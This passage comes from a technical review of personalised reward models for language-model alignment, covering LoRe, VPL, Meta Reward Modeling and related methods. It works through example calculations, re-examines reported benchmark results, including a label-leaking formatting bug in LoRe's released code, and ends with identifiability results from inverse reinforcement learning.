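where σ is the logistic function. Suppose response A has features (0.8, 0.2) and response B has (0.3, 0.9). The difference is (0.5, −0.7).

- A user with weights (1.5, −0.5) gets a reward difference of 0.75 + 0.35 = 1.1, and prefers A with probability 0.75.
- A user with weights (−0.5, 1.5) gets −0.25 − 1.05 = −1.3, and prefers A with probability 0.21.

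A single reward with the average weights, (0.5, 0.5), would predict 0.48 for both of them. (The features don't come with names, and they are unique only up to mixing, so the first one need not correspond to anything as tidy as "detail".)

### LoRe: a small basis of rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, take this idea from recommender systems. Imagine a table P with a row for each user and a column for each item, which records how much every user likes every item. Most of the table is empty, because nobody rates more than a few items. But if tastes are simple enough, P is close to a product of two much smaller tables,

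P = WR,

where each row of W holds one user's weights and each row of R holds one basis reward for all the items. A film service can store a column of R for every film. A language model can produce far too many responses for that, so LoRe computes the basis rewards from the embedding e(x, y):

R(x, y) = M e(x, y).

The embedding has 4,096 numbers and comes from a frozen, pretrained reward model. The matrix M has one row for each basis reward, and the number of rows is the main setting to choose. Bose and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 and kept the number that worked best on held-out data.

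Training fits M and all the users' weights together, by minimising

Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ log(1 + exp(−w_i · (R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)))).

The inner sum runs over the n_i comparisons from user i. Dividing by n_i gives every user the same influence, however many questions they answered. When a new user arrives, LoRe freezes M and minimises the same loss over only that user's weights. With five basis rewards and 643 training users, the model has about 24,000 trainable parameters, and each new user adds five.

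LoRe also requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which rules out the weights of both users in the example. It can still represent these users by learning their two rewards as its basis, with weights (1, 0) for the first user and (0, 1) for the second. Every other user's reward must then be a mixture of these two. LoRe could not represent a more extreme version of the first user, with weights (3, −2) on the original features, no matter how many questions they answered, unless training had produced a more extreme basis reward.

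Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets:

- PersonalLLM has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, scored by ten existing reward models. A simulated user's reward is a weighted mixture of the ten scores. The 1,000 training users gave 45 answers each and the 1,000 unseen users gave nine.
- Reddit TLDR contains comparisons of summaries by real annotators. Bose and colleagues used 20 annotators for training, with up to 150 answers each, and 20 as unseen users with 50 answers each.
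- PRISM contains real people's ratings of their own conversations with language models. There were 643 training users and 643 unseen users, with about four comparisons each.

The table gives the percentage of unseen users' held-out comparisons that each method predicted correctly. PAL represents a user by an ideal point and predicts that the user will prefer responses near it. VPL, described below, infers a user vector.

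| Method | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | Reddit TLDR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 76.1 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| One reward for all users | 86.4 | 64.3 | 61.0 |
| VPL | 86.5 | 62.7 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 86.5 | 63.8 | 59.0 |
| LoRe | 93.3 | 66.7 | 71.0 |

The simulated users suit LoRe unusually well because their rewards are mixtures with non-negative weights that sum to 1, as LoRe assumes. They are also simple, since nearly all the users in the table follow just one of the ten reward models. Bose and colleagues describe another group as "near uniform", but the distribution they drew the weights from puts most of a typical member's weight on one or two reward models. In that group, LoRe beat a single reward by 3 points instead of 7.

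The 10-point lead on PRISM is unreliable, though it would otherwise seem the best evidence because it comes from real people who gave very few answers. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that LoRe's released code formats the chosen response as ordinary text and the rejected one as a Python list, in brackets and quotation marks. A model can therefore identify the chosen response from the formatting alone. Fixing this reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. LoRe's developers indicated in private correspondence that the bug had affected their published figures. How it did so is unclear, because a model that relied on the brackets should have scored far above 71%, and the single reward should also have benefited if it was trained on the same files.

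### Many raters or many answers?

Barreto and colleagues arrived at the same architecture independently and call it a reward-feature model. Their weights can take any value, so both users in the example fit directly. They also train the language model that computes the features instead of leaving it frozen. Fitting a new user's weights is then logistic regression, a convex problem, which means that gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local solution. (The loss printed in the paper leaves out the logistic function and would take logarithms of negative numbers. The text makes clear what they meant.)

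Their main theoretical question is how to divide a budget of answers among raters. Suppose m raters give n answers each. The gap between the loss on the training data and the loss over the whole population then depends mainly on

(V_between + V_within / n) / m.

V_within measures how much the loss varies across one rater's answers, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. Extra answers from the same raters reduce only the V_within term, so some error remains no matter how many questions they answer. With V_within = 0.2, V_between = 0.05 and a budget of 1,000 answers, the expression is 0.00025 for 1,000 raters who answer once each. For ten raters who answer 100 times each, it is 0.0052, about 20 times as large.

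By this measure, a developer should recruit as many raters as possible and ask each of them one question. *SIRL*'s simulations seem to contradict this, since spreading a fixed number of answers over more people did not reliably help. But the formula does not count the answers needed to fit each rater's weights. Barreto and colleagues treat this fitting as part of the model when they apply their theory to new users, and it requires a separate sample of answers from every rater, which someone who answers only one question cannot provide.

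The experiments used about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, relabeled by simulated raters. Each rater either likes or dislikes each of 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 different raters. The model did not receive these features and had to learn its own. After ten answers from each of 500 held-out raters, it predicted about 70% of their preferences correctly.

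One baseline shows that the model needs information about users while it is learning the reward features. Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the pooled answers, without telling it who had given which, then refitted its last layer to each new user. This did no better than using the pooled model without refitting. The model had evidently not learned the features on which users disagreed, so there was nothing useful to reweight. Two general-purpose language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also received the ten answers in their prompts and did no better than chance. Both models are old, so this is weak evidence about what current ones can infer from ten examples.

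When choosing among up to 40 candidate responses per prompt, the personalised model also picked the simulated user's preferred response more often than the single reward did. Its advantage grew with the number of candidates.

In a test closer to real preferences, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models in place of users. They trained on all but one of them and adapted to the last with 50 answers. Their method matched or beat the baselines in most cases, but they had kept only examples on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority. The benefit would be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions.

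### Variational Preference Learning: inferring the user from past answers

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, do not fit any weights for a new user. Their method, VPL, has an encoder that reads a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a latent context variable z, much as PEMIRL's inference network reads a demonstration. For language models it works as follows:

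1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding.
2. A small network combines the two embeddings in each comparison, with the preferred one marked, into one vector.
3. An attention layer, which learns how much each input should count, combines the vectors from all the user's comparisons. It outputs a normal distribution over z.
4. The reward network receives the embedding of a new response together with a value of z drawn from this distribution, and returns the reward r(s, z).

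Training needs to know only which answers came from the same person. It maximises

E[log p(y | A, B, z)] − KL(q(z | answers) ‖ p(z)),

where y is the user's choice between A and B. The first term is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, computed with rewards that depend on z. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q has moved from a fixed prior p(z). It keeps users close together in the space of vectors, so that the reward network learns to give sensible rewards for values of z between those of the training users.

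A user vector is worth having only if it improves the log-likelihood of the user's answers by more than the penalty. Suppose z is a single number, the prior is a standard normal distribution, and the encoder gives a user a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalty is then about 2.3. If knowing z raises the predicted probability of the user's actual choice from 50% to 95%, the log-likelihood improves by 0.64 per answer, so the total improvement exceeds the penalty only if the vector helps to predict at least four answers.

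Poddar and colleagues found that on larger datasets they also had to show the model each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different selection of the same user's other answers. This taught the encoder to recognise the user from any such selection.

### Rewards on different scales

When users answer consistently, comparisons say little about the size of a reward. If someone always chooses A over B, a difference of 5 already predicts this with 99.3% probability, and a difference of 50 fits even better. VPL can therefore learn rewards ten times as large for one value of z as for another. (The paper's own illustration, rewards of 100 and 50 against 50 and 0, changes only the offset, because the difference is 50 in both cases.)

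This hardly affects predictions of who prefers what, but it matters when a robot trains one policy for all users, since the users with the largest rewards dominate the training. Poddar and colleagues replace the raw reward of a state with the probability that the user prefers it to another state from the data:

r′(A, z) = average over B of P(A preferred to B | z).

This value always lies between 0 and 1. A state that beats nearly all others gets about 0.99, whether its raw reward was 5 or 50 higher than theirs. The change improved the trained policies in simulated control tasks.

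In those tasks, a robot had to infer from comparisons where a user wanted something to go. In a maze, for example, users preferred goals of different colours, and in another task a robot had to put a bowl in one of five places. A single reward averaged the users' goals, and policies trained on it failed. With VPL, the maze agent did about as well as one that knew the goal. Choosing the questions that revealed the most about z gave the same performance with half as many questions.

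For language models, Poddar and colleagues tested only how well the reward predicts preferences. They simulated users from UltraFeedback's scores for separate qualities. With two types of user, one who prefers the more helpful response and one who prefers the more honest, VPL on GPT-2, a small model, predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a single reward. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The single reward was bound to be near 50% with two types because the researchers had removed the pairs on which both types agreed.

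Each user answered between two and eight questions from a fixed list. When the researchers reversed a quarter of these answers at test time, VPL still outperformed the single reward, and it was more robust when users had answered more questions. With half reversed, the answers carried no information, and VPL performed about as well as the single reward.

However, the test users belonged to the same two or four types as the training users, so the encoder only had to identify a type seen in training. Barreto and colleagues note that Poddar and colleagues did not measure how well VPL works for people outside the training population. In an approximate reproduction of the four-type test, Barreto and colleagues' model scored 61.6%, practically the same as VPL. This suggests that, for user types seen in training, an inferred vector predicts preferences about as well as fitted weights.

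### When the reward model ignores the vector

If the penalty outweighs the vector's improvement to predictions, the best solution is to ignore the answers and return the prior for every user, which is called posterior collapse. VPL's penalty makes this more likely, so the vector stays informative only if users' disagreements are large and predictable enough. PEMIRL's mutual-information term guards against a similar failure.

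*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) documents collapse in VPL and describes a simple check, which is to reverse all of a user's answers, as if someone with the opposite tastes had given them, and run the encoder again. A working encoder gives a clearly different z, while a collapsed one gives nearly the same z. The check needs no new data, so anyone training such a model can run it before concluding that the system is personalised.

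*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) also uses the term for VPL's failure in two simulated control environments, a humanoid and a robot kitchen. There the encoder began to output undefined numbers and training broke down. This numerical failure may have a different cause.

### Groups, and a choice between models

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, had earlier trained a network to infer preferences from examples, but for groups of people. Their transformer module runs alongside the language model and uses a few of a group's preferences to predict which outputs the group will prefer. They meta-trained it on several groups and tested it on three tasks that involved matching human opinions. It was more accurate than fine-tuning or putting examples in the prompt, and needed fewer preferences from each group. Because the method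 treats each group as one task, it predicts the group's preferences even for a member who disagrees with the others.

*Learning to Route LLMs from Implicit Cost-Performance Preferences via Meta-Learning* (Zeng, Tang and Ding, 2026) applies the same kind of inference to choosing which model should answer a query. A new user sees responses from an expensive model and a cheap one, with their prices, and picks the one they consider the better deal. A network turns each choice into a vector, and the average of these vectors is z. The system then uses z and the text of each new query to choose a model.

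The router performed well after about six user choices. Improvement levelled off after 18, when the router made the ideal choice about 86% of the time. So few user choices were enough because Zeng and colleagues simulated the users, who in the main experiments differed only in one number, how much they valued quality relative to price. Learning a preference about the content of responses would probably take more user choices.

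A user can also be described in words. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of personalised reward models, used a language model to summarise users' histories into short personas for training data, partly because many personalised reward models rely on user identifiers or interaction logs. Any model that reads text can use a written persona, whereas a user vector works only with the reward network it was trained with.

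### Few answers, contradictory answers and unfamiliar users

When a new user has answered only one question, LoRe's best fit puts all the weight on whichever basis reward most favours the chosen response, so it treats the user as a pure example of one type. If the weights are unrestricted, ten answers and 32 features will almost always allow some set of weights to fit every answer. Multiplying those weights by ten fits even better, so a penalty or a limit on training has to keep them finite. VPL doesn't fit weights for each new user, and its training encourages the encoder to stay near the prior when the answers reveal little.

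With more answers, fitted weights have the advantage. When Bose and colleagues increased the number of answers from new users, LoRe improved steadily while VPL barely changed, because its encoder produced almost the same vector as before. (Some of these curves come from PRISM and may share the formatting error.)

Both approaches can handle disagreement between users, but inconsistent choices by one user are harder. Suppose somebody picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday. Unrestricted weights can shrink to zero, which means no preference, but LoRe's weights must sum to 1. If its basis consists of the two rewards from the example, the best fit is 54% of the first user's reward and 46% of the second's, the only mixture that gives A and B equal reward. That mixture might describe the person accurately, or they might have clicked carelessly, and a weight vector doesn't indicate which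 is more likely. VPL's distribution over z can in principle represent this uncertainty by widening.

How well these methods handle an unfamiliar user depends on whether the person combines known features in a new way or cares about something new. Unrestricted weights can express any combination of the learned features, including combinations that no training user had, while LoRe can only mix its basis rewards. VPL depends on how two networks respond to a pattern of answers they have never seen, and as with PEMIRL, further answers can't move the reward outside the family of rewards it has learned.

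Both approaches fail if the person cares about something the features don't capture. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) formalizes this as a requirement that the training users' weights together reveal every direction in the shared representation that matters for decisions.

Some newer methods combine the approaches. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) keeps a shared basis but infers each user's place in it, and the uncertainty of that estimate, from a reference set of answers. *One Adapts to Any* keeps the weights and uses meta-learning to find a good starting point for them. It also compares several of these methods on PRISM and Reddit TLDR.

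### Simulated users and real ones

Nearly all the large gains so far come from simulated users. These users answer reliably, differ in ways the researchers chose, and often disagree on most of the test questions because the researchers removed the questions on which they agreed. VPL gained 25 points over a single reward with two simulated user types. LoRe gained at most 7 points with users simulated by mixtures of reward models, and 2 points with the real annotators of Reddit TLDR.

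Even those 2 points may come from LoRe learning a better reward for people in general, rather than from personalisation. Its new users might have done just as well with the average of the training users' weights, but Bose and colleagues did not test this.

Eldagla and colleagues did run this test, using a variant of LoRe that separates the two possibilities. They write each user's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

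where w̄ is common to everyone and δ_u is the user's deviation, and they penalise large deviations. This is close to Gleave and Habryka's penalty on the distance from the mean, but with learned features. The weights can be negative. Setting every δ_u to zero shows how much of the accuracy comes from the common part.

They tested the variant on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a larger dataset of real people's preferences. They used 200 users from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. On this dataset, the pretrained reward model correctly predicted 64% of held-out comparisons, LoRe 61% and the new variant 67%. LoRe had fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons, so it had mostly memorised them. Removing all the individual deviations from the variant changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so its gain came entirely from the common part. Users who supplied more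 than 200 comparisons benefited no more than the others. On PRISM too, a reward fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a reward fitted to another user.

Adaptation to unseen users did not help either. For 60 people held out of training, the common weights alone correctly predicted 66.6% of comparisons. Adding a personal deviation fitted to five of a user's answers reduced accuracy to 65.4%, and with 50 answers it was still 66.1%. The user's own data caused mild negative transfer because it contained more noise than information about how the user differed from everyone else.

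Eldagla and colleagues tested whether their method could detect individual preferences, because a method that couldn't would give the same results. They created 60 synthetic personas who often disagreed about the same responses. A single reward predicted 52% of the personas' choices, while personal rewards predicted 91%. They also altered PRISM's embeddings so that two groups of users had opposite preferences, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with 15 comparisons per user. The method can therefore find strong individual preferences with roughly as much data as PRISM provides.

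But both controls used planted preferences that the embeddings were certain to contain. The embeddings came from a frozen reward model with a single output for all users, and in Barreto and colleagues' experiments, features learned from pooled answers were useless for telling users apart. The embeddings may therefore have lacked information about real differences between people before Eldagla and colleagues fitted anything. Training the language model itself on answers labelled by user might recover some of that information. Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what their method can recover from these embeddings and data, and do not claim that people lack individual preferences.

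All these tests measure whether a model can predict a choice between two existing responses. Users of a personalised system care more about whether its new responses are better. In *PRISM-X* (2026), which tests personalised fine-tuning with human and simulated users, participants held two-minute conversations with four models at once, then ranked the models by preference and, separately, by how personalised the models felt. The two rankings can differ, since a reply that mentions someone's hobbies can feel personal without being more useful.

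## Meta-learning each user's weights: Meta Reward Modeling

LoRe fits a new user's weights to that user's answers alone, so the weights can easily overfit when there are only a handful of answers. In January 2026, Cai, Li and colleagues proposed Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) as a remedy in *One Adapts to Any*. MRM uses MAML to learn starting weights from many users, so that each new user's answers only have to adjust them.

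### Two base rewards and one small step

Like LoRe, MRM starts from the embeddings of a frozen reward model. It learns two base reward functions, φ₁ and φ₂, and gives user i the reward

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ₁(x, y) + w_i2 φ₂(x, y).

Unlike LoRe's weights, these weights can take any value. Multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking, so only the balance between the two base rewards distinguishes one user from another.

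Training follows MAML, usually with two users at a time. It uses 10% of each user's training comparisons for adaptation and holds out the rest. The inner step changes only the user's weights, while the outer step updates the shared starting weights and the base functions. For a new user, the inner step uses all the answers the user has given.

Suppose two responses differ by (0.5, −0.7) on the base rewards and the starting weights are (0.6, 0.4). The reward difference is 0.02, so the model predicts a 50.5% chance that the user prefers the first response. If the user does prefer it, a gradient step of size 1 changes the weights to about (0.85, 0.05) and raises the probability to 60%.

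The published settings allow a much smaller change. Cai and colleagues take one inner step with Adam, an optimiser whose first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. The example code in their model card, *Meta Reward Modeling (MRM)* (2026), starts a new Adam optimiser for each user, and the evaluation script for PRISM uses one step with a learning rate of 0.001. With these settings, the example weights would become (0.601, 0.399), and the probability would rise from 50.50% to 50.53%. Each of the two weights can only go up or down by about 0.001, so all users would share about four different rewards.

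Such a step can still matter if the starting weights are close to zero and the base rewards are large. The outer step could learn this arrangement, which would suit a population with two opposite tastes. But if most users agree, training is unlikely to move the starting weights toward zero, and the adapted rewards will be nearly identical across users. Cai and colleagues do not report the learned starting weights or the accuracy before adaptation, which would show how much the user's own answers contribute.

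### How harder users get more weight

Ordinary MAML adds up the held-out losses of all users. Cai and colleagues worry that this favours the majority, so they give more weight to users whom the adapted reward still predicts badly. They replace each user's held-out loss L_i with

σ((L_i − τ) / γ) · L_i,

where σ is the logistic function. The threshold τ is the (1 − ρ) quantile of the losses in the batch, so a fraction ρ of the users lie above it. The number γ controls how abruptly the weight changes around the threshold. The researchers set both ρ and γ to 0.5.

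With two users whose losses are 0.4 and 0.9, the threshold is the midpoint, 0.65. The easier user's loss gets a weight of 0.38 and the harder user's a weight of 0.62. (The printed loss is a sum over a user's comparisons, which would make people who answered more questions look harder. An average avoids this.)

The formula doesn't distinguish between the possible causes of a high loss. The user may have unusual tastes, which the model should learn, or may have answered carelessly. On PRISM, where each user has few comparisons, a few surprising answers are also enough to put someone above the threshold.

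Cai and colleagues found that emphasizing the hardest users too strongly made results worse. With eight users per batch, focusing on the hardest 10% gave lower accuracy than focusing on the hardest half, both on average and for the worst-predicted users. Very small values of γ also worked badly, and were even worse than ignoring all users below the threshold. The researchers attribute this to unstable gradients. Judging from the formula, one possible source is the derivative of the weight, which includes a term proportional to 1/γ that can become very large for a user close to the threshold.

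### PRISM and Reddit TLDR with half the users held out

Cai and colleagues tested MRM on PRISM and Reddit TLDR, with nearly the same set-up as Bose and colleagues. PRISM had 1,287 users with about six dialogues each, and TLDR had 40 annotators with about 3,750 comparisons each. In both datasets, they treated half the users as unseen and kept half of every user's data for testing. They repeated everything with 20 random splits.

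The table gives the percentage of unseen users' test comparisons that each method predicted correctly, averaged over users.

| Method | PRISM | TLDR, 100 per training user | TLDR, 150 per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model, older version | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| One reward for all users | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| MRM, older embeddings | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
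| MRM, newer embeddings | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

The second-to-last row gives the fair comparison because MRM there uses the same embeddings as most of the baselines, including the three trained ones in the table. These embeddings come from the older version of Skywork-Reward, the pretrained reward model. The newer version is itself better at predicting these users' choices, by 0.6 points on PRISM and 1.9 on TLDR. With the older embeddings, MRM beats the single reward by 0.7 points on PRISM and by 1.2 or 1.3 on TLDR. It beats LoRe by 1.8 points on PRISM but only 0.4 or 0.7 on TLDR.

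Over seen and unseen PRISM users together, MRM scores 64.9% with the older embeddings and 65.3% with the newer ones, compared with 64.4% for the single reward. The 64.4% is probably a misprint, because it is slightly higher than the single reward's results for both seen users (64.3%) and unseen users (64.2%). The paper's headline improvements of 1.1% to 2.1% are relative, and they compare MRM using the newer embeddings with other methods that mostly use the older ones. The paper marks the improvements as statistically significant only for the newer embeddings.

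Cai and colleagues chose the number of training epochs for each dataset by "held-out evaluation", and the scripts released with *One Adapts to Any* measure accuracy on the test set at intervals during training. If they used those test scores to choose when to stop training, that choice could also account for part of a half-point lead.

On PRISM, LoRe does worse here than a single reward, although Bose and colleagues reported a 10-point lead. The formatting error in LoRe's released code may explain that lead. The new accuracies are all between 59% and 66% and show no sign of the same leak. PRISM results are also hard to compare between papers. VPL, for example, scored about 6 points higher on unseen users here than in Bose and colleagues' experiments. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports 58.3% for VPL on a filtered version of the dataset, using an 8-billion-parameter model.

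### What the ablations compare

Without meta-learning, MRM's accuracy on unseen PRISM users falls from 64.9% to 63.1%, the largest drop of any ablation. This version trains each user's weights separately, much as LoRe does, and LoRe also scored 63.1%. The drop shows that starting from learned weights is better than fitting them from scratch when users have only a few answers.

However, both versions without a learned starting point do worse than the single reward, at 64.2%. Most of the 1.8 points that meta-learning adds therefore make up for points lost by fitting each user separately. A better test would keep MRM's architecture and training but set the inner step size to zero, as Lin and colleagues did when they compared MAML with joint training across languages. MRM beats the single reward, which is close to this control, by 0.7 points.

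Replacing the two base rewards with one small network, which the inner and outer steps both update, reduced accuracy to 63.8%. Removing the extra weight on hard users reduced it to 64.5%.

When Cai and colleagues increased the number of base rewards from one to two, accuracy rose slightly, and adding more made little difference. With one base reward, a user's weight only rescales the reward, so every user gets the same predictions as long as the weights are positive. The slight improvement from a second base reward is therefore the experiments' closest measure of the value of personalisation, but it could also come from a second output making the shared reward easier to learn.

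Apart from any gain in accuracy, Meta Reward Modeling uses few parameters. With two linear outputs and no bias terms, it needs 8,192, about a third of what LoRe needs with five base rewards on PRISM, and each additional user adds only two. Adapting to a new user also takes almost no computation.

### The worst tenth of users

Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the users whose preferences each method predicts worst. With the older embeddings, MRM averages 37.9% on the worst tenth of unseen PRISM users, 43.9% on the worst fifth and 53.2% on the worst half. It beats the baselines in all three groups. The researchers interpret the low figures, some of which are below random guessing, as evidence that current methods fail people with diverse or atypical preferences.

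Low figures would appear even if no user were harder to predict than any other. Suppose the model has a 65% chance of getting any given comparison right, whoever the user is, and each user is tested on ten. It will usually get six or seven right, but for some users it will get only three or four. If the worst tenth are picked out after the test, they will be those users, and by the binomial distribution their average accuracy would be about 37%.

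This calculation depends heavily on the number of test comparisons per user. Chance alone would put the worst tenth at about 21% with four comparisons and about 46% with 20. Cai and colleagues do not report the number for PRISM. Bose and colleagues, whose procedure they follow, used half of each unseen user's dialogues for adaptation, an average of 3.87 comparisons, and the other half for testing, which suggests about four test comparisons per user.

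But Cai and colleagues' users probably had more than four comparisons each. With only four, chance alone would put the worst tenth at 21% and real differences between users would push it lower, yet the reported figure is well above 21%. PRISM's conversations have several turns, so three test dialogues with about three comparisons each would give nine or ten.

Ten fits the results closely. If everyone had the same true accuracy of 64.9%, the worst tenth, fifth and half would average 37.2%, 43.6% and 52.6%, all within a point of the reported figures. The same calculation also accounts for most of the differences between MRM and its ablations:

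| Version of MRM | All unseen users (%) | Worst tenth, reported (%) | Worst tenth, by chance with ten comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9 | 37.9 | 37.2 |
| No extra weight on hard users | 64.5 | 37.2 | 36.6 |
| One network instead of two base rewards | 63.8 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| No meta-learning | 63.1 | 36.1 | 35.7 |

Removing the extra weight on hard users lowers accuracy for the worst tenth of users by 0.7 points. The small drop in average accuracy would account for about 0.6 points of that, and the results vary by almost a point between splits. So there is no sign that the reweighting helps hard users in particular.

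This does not prove that all PRISM users are equally predictable. The match depends on a guess about the number of comparisons per user, and if each user had 20, 37.9% would be strong evidence of real differences. The researchers could test this by splitting each user's test comparisons in two, picking the worst tenth of users on one half and measuring those users' accuracy on the other. If those users were unlucky, their accuracy would return to about 65%.

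Reddit TLDR is better suited to this question because each person has about 1,900 test comparisons, so chance moves an individual's accuracy by only about one point. MRM also did best there on the users with the lowest accuracy. However, the worst tenth of 20 unseen users is just two people, so this result may not hold for other hard users.

### Reruns later in 2026

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) removes the main problem with the original comparison by giving MRM, LoRe and the single reward the same newer embeddings. It tests them on two datasets with simulated users, PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2, and two with real users, Reddit TLDR and Chatbot Arena, which contains people's choices between chatbot replies. The table shows accuracy on unseen users, with 100 comparisons per training user on TLDR.

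| Method | PersonalLLM | HelpSteer2 | Reddit TLDR | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model, newer version | 82.4 | 67.4 | 64.6 | 76.9 |
| One reward for all users | 89.0 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 78.1 |
| LoRe | 94.0 | 70.1 | 68.4 | 78.4 |
| MRM | 92.0 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 77.2 |
| PerSPL | 95.5 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 81.0 |

MRM's accuracy on TLDR is 69.8%, close to the 69.6% in the original paper. MRM beats LoRe on TLDR and HelpSteer2 but not on the other two datasets. On Chatbot Arena, it does slightly worse than the single reward, but that test had only 38 users and 571 test comparisons, too few to distinguish methods a point or two apart.

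The single reward is a poor baseline in these runs. On HelpSteer2 and TLDR it did worse than the pretrained model it was built on, and its TLDR accuracy was 3.5 points lower than in Cai and colleagues' experiments, despite the newer embeddings. MRM's 5.5-point lead over it on TLDR is therefore probably inflated.

PerSPL's ablations provide the most useful evidence for judging meta-learning. They test the architecture PerSPL shares with LoRe, trained only on labelled comparisons, without meta-learning or PerSPL's additions. This plain version scored 69.7% on TLDR and 71.1% on HelpSteer2, practically the same as MRM's 69.8% and 70.9%. With 150 comparisons per training user on TLDR, both scored 69.6%. LoRe's released implementation scored up to 2 points lower than the plain version. MRM's lead over LoRe on these datasets may therefore come from better training settings, such as the learning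 rate and the number of base rewards, and a learned starting point may not be necessary.

PerSPL also learns from responses that nobody has compared. After a first round of training, it estimates for each user which reward scores usually belong to chosen responses. It then labels responses from a shared pool as ones the user would probably choose or reject, leaves out the uncertain ones, and trains again.

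This requires scores that are comparable between prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not provide. Scores of 101 and 100 for one pair fit as well as 1 and 0 for another, even though the rejected response in the first pair then scores far higher than the chosen one in the second. PerSPL therefore penalises the square of each pair's average score, which pulls both pairs toward 0.5 and −0.5. For unseen users, the penalty and the extra data together added only 0.4 points on TLDR, or 0.7 with the larger training set, and 0.1 on HelpSteer2.

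Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested MRM with small language models and four comparisons per simulated user. On Poddar and colleagues' test with two user types, MRM correctly predicted about 70% of choices, compared with 50% for a single reward. So the method can personalise a reward when users differ strongly and belong to types seen in training. With four types, its lead shrank to between 1 and 4 percentage points.

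Wang and colleagues argue that a few weights on shared rewards are too restrictive for complex preferences. Their alternative, P-TTT, changes whole matrices inside the language model. For each comparison, it updates a matrix W by

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the network's internal vectors for the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction associated with higher reward, and η is the step size. After the update, a new response whose vector resembles that of a chosen response tends to get a higher reward. Training adjusts the whole language model so that, after these updates, it predicts the user's other choices. The method again has an inner and an outer step, but the inner step is a single formula that needs no backpropagation.

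P-TTT beat MRM by 2 to 6 points on all three datasets tested. The larger inner update may not be the only reason. The researchers fine-tuned the whole language model for P-TTT, whereas MRM's original code works with frozen embeddings, and no choice of starting weights can restore information that those embeddings leave out.

Another recent method, *P-GenRM*, turns a user's past preferences into a written persona and scoring rubric that can change with the situation. It also draws on the preferences of similar users. The reported gains are an average of about 2.3% over earlier methods on benchmarks of personalised reward models, and a further 3% from combining several scoring schemes at test time.

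Cai and colleagues note that their method assumes fixed preferences, although people's preferences may change over time. Their experiments and both later reruns tested only predictions of people's choices.

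## What many tasks can and cannot identify

When a learned reward fails for a new user, more data may or may not help, and experiments with real users rarely show which. Several formal results distinguish the two cases, but each relies on assumptions about the tasks, people and features that often don't hold in reward learning.

### One behaviour, many rewards

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out every reward that explains a given behaviour. They consider an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. Let λ be the size of the bonus and γ the discount factor, which is the value today of a reward of 1 one step later. If the agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the rewards that produce exactly this behaviour are

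R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and v can be any function of the state. With 100 states, 100 numbers remain free, even for an observer who knows the behaviour perfectly. PEMIRL's second network, h, has the same form as the v terms here, which is why it could guide learning without changing the best behaviour.

Suppose a person carrying coffee turns right 73% of the time. With λ = 1, turning right must be worth 1 more in total than turning left. The advantage could be immediate, because the laptop is on the left, or it could come one step later, because the sofa is on the right. With γ = 0.9, an immediate reward of 1 and a later reward of 1.11 predict the same behaviour. If somebody then moves the sofa to the left, a robot that had learned the immediate reward would still turn right 73% of the time, while one that had learned the later reward would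 do so only 27%.

Preference comparisons leave less of the reward undetermined than demonstrations do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a user picks A over B 73% of the time, A's reward is about 1 higher than B's, so enough answers determine the reward of every option up to an additive constant. If users only compare replies to the same prompt, each prompt has its own unknown constant.

### The same reward in a second environment

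Watching the same person after the sofa has moved can settle the question. If r is the immediate advantage of going right and w is the later advantage of reaching the sofa, the original behaviour gives r + 0.9w = 1. If the person now turns right 31% of the time, then r − 0.9w = −0.8, so r = 0.1 and w = 1, and the sofa accounts for nearly all of the original preference for going right. Watching a second person in the original room would also settle it, if they had the same reward but a different discount factor. With γ = 0.5, they would turn right 65% of the time.

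Cao and colleagues prove that the behavior of two agents with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant if their environments or discount factors differ enough. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no decision, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such ambiguity representational and distinguish it from experimental ambiguity, which more environments can remove.

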